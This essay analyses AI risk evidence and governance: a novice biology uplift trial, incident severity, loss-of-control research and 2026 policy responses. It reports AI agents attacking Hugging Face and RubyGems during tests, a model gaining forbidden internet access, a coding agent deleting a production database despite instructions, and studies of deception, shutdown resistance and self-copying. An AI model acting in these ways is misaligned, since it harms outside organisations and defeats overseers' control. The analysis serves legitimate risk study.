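In their forecasts, experts assume some link between a model's knowledge and what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that link in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

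Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. AI probably helped a little. The results make a huge benefit unlikely,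 but they don't clearly show that there was no benefit.

The trial also affects how to read the 1.5% forecast. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists on the written test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts hadn't expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecast had become 1.5%. But o3 was one of the models available in the trial, and the novices who had it didn't clearly outperform those who didn't. The test seems to be a better measure of how useful a model is to someone who already knows which questions to ask. The trial therefore weakens the argument that a high-scoring model would let a beginner make a weapon, but it provides much less evidence about what a trained biologist with bad intentions could do.

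*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how a separate panel of forecasters responded to the trial. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028, defined here as 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result. They also estimated the risk under different possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore went with roughly a fourfold increase in estimated risk. It makes sense that risk would rise more slowly than skill, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and somewhere to work, none of which the trial measured.

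Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The models in the trial are also now well over a year old, and the hacking tests show how much can change in that time.

### The harm so far

The severity of harm that has already happened should in principle be easier to study. In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed what people mean by loss of control over AI and found that no real-world case yet matched the scale of the scenarios in the literature. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything. In another, OpenAI's Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

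Larger incidents followed in 2026. In December, Engadget mentioned that an AI-powered hack had taken down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. It didn't give the cost or explain how much the AI had contributed. A similar outage could have happened without AI, so this one doesn't show by itself that more capable AI is making failures worse.

Measuring a trend in severity would require a database that graded every incident on the same scale of harm and recorded how much people were using AI at the time. The AI Incident Database depends on news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor have pointed out, and news coverage changes for reasons unrelated to severity.

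Suppose that 100 AI incidents happen every year, of which ninety cost $10,000 each and ten cost $1 million each. In the first year, journalists report half of the small incidents and all of the large ones, so the average reported cost is $190,000. Two years later, small incidents are no longer news, and journalists report only a tenth of them but still report all of the large ones. The average reported cost is now about $531,000. Severity appears to have almost tripled, although the incidents are the same.

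New reporting rules can instead lower the average severity of recorded incidents by adding small ones that nobody would have published. The definition of loss of control also affects which incidents are counted. The EU's code of practice describes it as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover an unwanted purchase. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A database built on the first definition might contain hundreds of minor incidents, while one built on the second might be empty.

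Counting only large incidents would reduce the bias, since a failure that shuts down a hundred hospitals is hard to miss. But wider use of AI could still produce a misleading trend. If losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, a hundred times as many incidents will typically make the largest loss a hundred times as large, even if AI is no more capable. Society would be worse off, but the cause would be the number of systems in use.

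### Rating severity and persistence separately

A failure can do a lot of damage because it happens quickly or because nobody can stop it. An outage that costs $10 billion in one day and a slow corruption of records that costs $100 million a day for 100 days cause the same total loss but call for different precautions. Stix and colleagues therefore rate loss-of-control scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people a failure affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including stopping the AI system from doing more.

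The researchers define three categories. A Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain, like the deleted database. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain, but people eventually do. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event.

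Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and four involved human extinction. In one Bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow drastically. Much of the harm that worries writers on loss of control is therefore very bad but recoverable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle harm of that kind.

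However, the researchers could not estimate persistence directly, so they used the same economic figure for both scales. Each scenario's two ratings are therefore identical, and the results can't show whether severe failures tend to persist. The top of the scale, about $550 trillion, is also a matter of convention. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each would make it 145 times as high. Because the taxonomy sorts scenarios that people have imagined, it provides terms for describing a trend in severity but no data on whether one exists.

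### The evidence on loss of control

Whether those scenarios could happen depends partly on whether AI systems have traits that would make them hard to control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight such traits, including strategic deception, resisting shutdown and copying themselves to other computers. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the trait it claimed to, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

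Their overall verdict, published in October 2026, is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with six assessments in favour and one against, but two of the six were too weak to support more than speculation. Two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study earned the top mark for applying to the real world, often because the experimenters had set up an artificial crisis or prompted the model towards the behaviour they were looking for.

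The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so some of this is out of date. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models distinguish tests from real use more often. Uuk and colleagues point out that no responsible researcher could run a fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous traits. They don't model how the traits would combine or how much harm would follow. A policymaker can reasonably conclude from the review that the danger deserves more research, but not that its severity is rising at any particular rate.

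### How defences and deployment change the slope

The potential severity of hacking seems to be rising with capability, mainly because models can attack better-protected networks, and more of them at once. In biology, the direct evidence shows a modest effect with older models, and the forecasts are more about how often large epidemics would happen than how large they would be. The strict position therefore has a plausible mechanism and strong technical evidence in one area, but nobody has shown that actual failures become more severe as capability rises, let alone as steeply as some of its supporters assume.

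The slope isn't a fixed property of the technology, either. The damage from a cyberattack is roughly the number of organisations hit, times the daily cost to each, times the number of days they take to recover. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Organisations hit | Daily cost to each | Days to recover | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's attacker | 100 | $1 million | 10 | $1 billion |
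| More capable AI, same defences | 1,000 | $1 million | 10 | $10 billion |
| More capable AI that resists removal | 1,000 | $1 million | 30 | $30 billion |
| More capable AI, recovery within a day | 1,000 | $1 million | 1 | $1 billion |

In the last row, faster recovery cancels out a tenfold increase in the attacker's reach. Britain's cyber security centre recommends this kind of preparation, including fixing known flaws within hours and being able to isolate and restore compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Defenders can also use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of the institute's research platform for flaws, and found and fixed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

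Criminals can remove the safeguards from open models, and defenders may now have less time before these models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag in hacking ability has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. A hospital that needs a year to repair its defences after a new capability appears would previously have been exposed for two to six months, and would now be exposed for five to eight. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

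Deployment affects severity even without an attacker because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a system's power depends on the access people give it. The coding system could delete a database only because someone had let it change live data. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access and permissions its task requires, but they also expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments towards using AI in defence, infrastructure and other places where mistakes do more harm. If they are right, the harm from a typical failure could grow even if AI stopped improving.

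## Whether governance failure becomes more or less likely

Expected loss depends on probability as well as severity, and that probability depends partly on how likely governance is to fail. More capable AI could make failure more likely by advancing faster than regulators can respond, or less likely by alarming governments and companies enough to make them act.

### Two opposed mechanisms

People who expect governance to weaken give two reasons, competition and officials' limited expertise. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) distinguishes failures of detection, in which nobody in authority recognises a danger, from failures of action, in which officials know about it but respond late or weakly. Rapid progress makes detection harder because officials' knowledge of AI systems soon goes out of date. Legislators have a similar problem. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*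 (2026) warns that they tend to define the future by what they know today. They had many proposals to consider by February 2026, when members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills on AI and state legislators about 1,200.

Competition can prevent action even when everyone sees the danger. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that countries seeking economic growth don't want rules that slow them down, and that rivals such as the United States and China cannot trust each other to respect limits on military AI. Companies face the same pressure, because one that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor whose system is just as dangerous.

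Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the opposite mechanism in June 2025, when an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to destroy human civilisation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he gives no number but says that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He is still optimistic because he sees a "self-modulating aspect", in which all of humanity would unite to prevent the disaster if the danger became high enough. He compares this to the way a large organisation can achieve almost anything once its people share a goal, but admits that it is very hard to organise all of humanity that way.

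Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to Pichai in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say policymakers they meet in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. Each side expects the other to deal with the danger, so concern can grow without anyone acting on it. Their account relies on their own meetings, and they wrote it in August 2025, so it does not cover later incidents.

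Pichai's argument also requires the response to grow faster than the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% without precautions, and precautions remove a tenth of it, leaving 9%. If the danger then rises to 40% and people respond much more strongly, removing half of it, the remaining chance is 20%, more than double what it was. To get back to 9%, they would have to remove more than three-quarters of the danger.

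They would also have to do it in time. If the danger doubles every six months and a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, the danger will grow eightfold in that time.

### Warnings that led to weak rules

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control. Bommasani and colleagues report that it compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned for years about poor computer security. A 1976 article had documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000.

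A court sentenced Morris to probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses his program exposed remained. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents and did not reform the network's basic security. By the time the internet became commercial, so many people and companies depended on its design that changing it was very difficult.

The incident's one lasting result was the creation of the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The GW Regulatory Studies Center dates government concern about cybersecurity to the day after the worm. In Wildavsky's terms, the country gained some resilience but very little anticipation. The Internet Governance Project's reviewer doubted that officials could have secured the network in the 1970s, but by 1988 officials had seen the danger firsthand.

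The tobacco industry held off strong rules for much longer. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Companies had confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on each packet saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. Weaker federal rules also overrode tougher state ones. The four largest companies did not settle with the states and territories until 1998, 44 years after the study. The settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

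Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the petroleum institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

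Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and point out that many of these companies have published safety frameworks. The comparison is still useful because AI companies also know more about their products than regulators do.

### Failures that led to better rules

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. American car makers resisted it, and the federal government did not require seat belts in all new cars until 1968. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws. Federal safety officials estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades.

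Building codes improved through what Bommasani and colleagues call "significant trial and error". Officials kept revising them as engineers learned more about earthquakes and fire, while builders continued to build houses. The aviation industry and its regulators have also learned from accidents. Everyone notices a crash, regulators can ground an aircraft type while investigators look for the cause, and the anonymous reporting programme that Frank described lets airlines learn from mistakes that caused no deaths.

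International rules have followed disasters too. Chatham House credits the Chernobyl accident with prompting international nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis with prompting stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had long understood both dangers, but governments accepted the rules only after a failure had overcome political resistance. China likewise made it a crime to create genetically modified babies only after a Chinese scientist, acting against a broad scientific consensus, announced the first such births in 2018.

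Chatham House argues that crises usually produce rules of some kind, and that the quality of those rules depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand. It does not conclude that crises are good for policy.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Four conditions seem likely to help a society learn from a failure: people can see the harm, they can identify its cause, someone independent of the industry has evidence, and there is time to respond. The table gives rough judgements of how well each of the six main cases meets these conditions and a fifth, that a fairly cheap fix would leave the product useful.

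| Case | Visible harm | Clear cause | Independent evidence | Time to respond | Cheap fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tobacco | After decades | Companies disputed it | Yes, but companies drowned it out | Yes | No |
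| Fossil fuels | Not at first | Companies disputed it | Some | Yes | No |

Time to act doesn't explain why some of the six cases succeeded and others failed, because officials had years in all of them. It may still matter for AI if officials have much less time. The lack of visible harm and a clear cause explains why governance of tobacco and fossil fuels failed, but the Morris worm met all four of the original conditions and still led to no structural reform.

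The fifth condition fits better. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a car with seat belts still takes people where they want to go. Cigarettes harm smokers and petrol harms the climate when used as intended, so an effective rule would have cut sales. Securing the internet would have required many separate organisations to adopt a redesign. If this is right, the AI industry will probably accept rules on testing and security fairly easily but fight any rule that limits how capable its systems can become.

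Six cases can't establish much, though. Bommasani and colleagues chose most of them to illustrate lessons, so they can't show how often failures lead to good rules, and with five conditions to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a given case. Nuclear weapons fit poorly. After 1945 nobody doubted the harm or its cause, but the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. Effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and a near-disaster over Cuba, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Competition between rivals can apparently block agreement even after a very clear warning.

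AI is also harder to govern than cars or houses in some ways. A country can enforce a building code within its borders, but software crosses borders easily. Drivers can lower their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI called the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to a research model used only internally,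 and said that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

In May, an attack forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to stop accepting new accounts for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the researchers are right, the first clear warning came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody recognised it in time. Such incidents also turned out to be far more common than they first seemed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic had reported similar events during its own tests.

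In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026, and OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI kept developing its models, and by December Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

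The pauses are evidence for Pichai's mechanism, because companies stopped valuable work after seeing a danger. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

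In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and then paused some work anyway. A company can be more cautious than its own rules require, but nothing obliges it to be as cautious next time.

Both mechanisms seem to influence the heads of the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for a coordinated slowdown, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They are worried enough to want to slow down, but they want their competitors to do the same.

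### The response in Washington

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would also require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

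The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill applies to systems companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Legislators can correct the wording, but the gap shows how easily a quick response can fail to cover the danger that prompted it. The bill was still in committee at the end of November.

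In September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House bill that would set security standards for companies. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, favoured making developers liable. The next day he and a Democratic colleague announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make both the developers of agents and the businesses that use them liable, in some cases criminally. Meanwhile, according to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider was rewriting its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

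On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

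The accord could lower the chance of failure if the companies keep to it, because outside auditors may find problems that staff have missed or have reason to ignore. But a company that falls behind its competitors can abandon the accord without breaking any law.

Without new rules, existing law has filled some of the gap, as it did after the Morris worm. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). An advocacy group has also sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". These cases could punish past conduct and deter some of its repetition, but investigators and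 judges usually act after the damage is done.

### Rules that were already on the way

The strongest legal powers any regulator has used in response to the incidents are European, but they didn't result from the incidents. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as the law had scheduled. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as a sign of active enforcement.

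Even with those powers, the AI Office has struggled to find out what happened. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, they can't report every incident, even when they are required to.

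It is also unclear how far the law reaches. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies to the incidents. Courts may have to decide. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On the official's reading, a company could run a dangerous test without breaking these rules until something went wrong.

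Some American state laws also have earlier origins. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that Illinois policymakers were considering annual outside audits of AI companies, and the state now has an audit law.

A federal law could weaken state regulation of AI. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. If Congress passed the original version, it could repeat what happened with tobacco, when weak national rules displaced stronger local ones.

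| Measure | Under way before July 2026? | Binding? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | Yes | Yes | Questions to companies; investigations possible |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as an earlier draft | If passed | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | If passed | In committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | If passed | Proposed |
| White House accord | No | No | Companies have set dates |

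### Whether the incidents worked as warnings

A warning incident is a limited failure that reveals a larger danger early enough to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. It showed that agents could attack an outside company on their own initiative during a test, and it did far less damage than the disasters people fear most. It also changed how companies behaved and gave regulators specific questions to ask, but by early December it had not clearly led to a new binding rule.

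The historical conditions help explain this mixed result. OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible, so the cause was fairly clear, and outside evaluators have examined some of the evidence. But most people felt no harm from the attack. Sterri and Skjelbred had warned that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch. OpenAI didn't dismiss this one, but it resumed training quickly after its September pause, and a quick repair can also reduce the pressure for a law.

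A new European ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent started to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm has identifiable victims, and the ban affects almost no other use of AI. Legislators can evidently write binding rules for AI when the harm is easy to see and the remedy is narrow. A rule against loss of control, by contrast, may need to restrict how companies train and use their most valuable systems.

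Voters may yet force Congress to act on AI. The Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau and colleagues report. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents, and the result may not be the rally Pichai predicted. The new House leadership has not committed to a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees.

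### What a single year can show

Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. American seat belt rules took nine years, so it is too early to conclude that the warning has failed. The absence of a law so far should change anyone's mind only slightly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that visible danger leads to strong rules and that it doesn't. They expect a 20% chance of a binding law within five months if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. When no law appears, their confidence that danger leads to strong rules should fall only from 50% to about 46%. If they had put the chances of a law within two and a half years at 70% and 20%, and there was still no law by then, their confidence should fall to about 27%.

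Legislators may not have that long with AI. If the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February holds, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete will grow about 34-fold in two years. A law that took two years to pass would have to cover very different systems from the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

A single year can't show whether governance is failing more often. Many of the known incidents involved one company's agents within a few months, so they may share a cause and shouldn't count as dozens of independent failures. Some were found only because companies and outside researchers started looking, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

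Better evidence should arrive soon. If the companies miss the accord's December and January deadlines without consequences, voluntary rules will look weaker. Pichai's argument will look stronger if the new Congress passes a law that would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, though this would show only that legislators can respond to an incident that leaves them time to act.

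## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

There have been too few serious AI failures to calculate a probability from, so most estimates come from asking people who study the subject. One of the most detailed surveys, by Saeri and colleagues, covers 24 risks, including governance failure, and is the source of the 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities.

### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The panel completed three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion.

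They did this for "business as usual", in which there are no new protections, and for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
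| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% |

The figures for governance failure are inferred. Saeri and colleagues give one range, 14–17%, for both competitive dynamics and governance failure, with competitive dynamics at the top. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and governance failure was not among the five that stayed above 10%, so its estimate falls between 5% and 10%.

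The 14% is the chance that inadequate rules and oversight lead to catastrophic harm, not the chance that AI governance fails. It combines the chance of failure with the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe. An expert who thought governance was 90% likely to fail, and a failure about 16% likely to cause catastrophe, would answer 14%. So would one who put those chances at 20% and 70%. The first expert should care most about limiting the damage from a failure, and the second about preventing the failure.

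As with the 21.5% figure, the business-as-usual scenario assumes part of the failure. For an expert who thinks existing rules are inadequate, the 14% is almost entirely an estimate of what would follow from that inadequacy.

Readers also can't add the 24 figures together, because the risks overlap. If weak rules let someone release a biological weapon, the deaths could count under governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but if they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

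### Reasons to discount the survey

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart, but this left them with a panel that has no record of accurate forecasting. Some members also nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

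The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If eight experts say 5% and two say 60%, the average is 16%, although most of the group thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The answer format may also affect the figures. Someone who had no idea how likely each of the five levels was, and so spread the 100 points evenly over them, would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest figures in the survey.

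Another problem, evident in the experts' written comments, is what they counted as a catastrophe. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably after dividing $100 billion by five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. Both are reasonable readings of the scale. But an expert who adds up five years of ordinary fraud is answering a different question from one who imagines a single attack that kills a million people, and the survey averages their answers.

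The survey is also vague about mitigations. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. Experts may therefore have imagined anything from voluntary testing to strict licensing. The fall from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics shows that the experts expect mitigations to help, but not which ones. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask what any mitigation would cost.

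For competitive dynamics, the study gives a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval indicates how much the average estimate might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

The ranking is not much more reliable than the percentages. Average severity for the top five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale, and different experts rated different risks. Policymakers can use the comparison between scenarios without believing any particular percentage. It is probably the most dependable result, because the same experts judged both scenarios and expected less harm from every risk when governments and companies took precautions.

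### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chances of disasters from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. It reported that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median estimates from superforecasters, who have a forecasting record, were 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, not just AI.

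*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and a second group of forecasters discussed the questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, far below their own Delphi survey's 14% for governance failure and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The two sets of numbers may conflict less than they appear to, because the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi survey's required one million. If every tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster ten times rarer, a 14% chance of at least a million deaths would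 imply a chance of about 0.02% of at least 800 million, which is inside the tournament range. Nobody knows whether deaths from AI would follow that pattern, and the Delphi definition also included financial losses. The gap between specialists and superforecasters is harder to attribute to differing definitions, because they answered the same questions.

Policymakers could choose between the groups by checking which one forecasts better. The organisers explain in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that they wanted to know whether short-run accuracy went together with particular views about the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up report, found that superforecasters and specialists had performed about equally well overall, so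 their near-term accuracy gives policymakers no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

Even a clear winner would have left room for doubt, because skill at predicting events three years away may not carry over to events 80 years away. In another project, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger looked for developments by 2030 that might bring their estimates closer. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

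Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is also a slow way to learn which estimates to trust. Suppose one group gives an event a 14% chance of happening within five years and another gives it 0.35%. If someone trusts both groups equally at the start and five years pass without the event, they should be only about 54% confident in the second group. If the event happened, the odds would be 40 to 1 in favour of the first group, but society would already have suffered the harm.

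### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that concrete evidence of an existential danger may come too late to act on. But they write that governments still have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about an alien invasion. Giving a speculative danger a probability can make the danger look better understood than it is.

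They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. Counting past cases doesn't work because there are no past AI takeovers, and comparisons with other events, such as one species driving another extinct, are too loose. Calculating from theory doesn't work either, because nobody has a tested theory of how societies and advanced AI will interact. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves weight only if the person's past judgements have proved accurate on similar questions.

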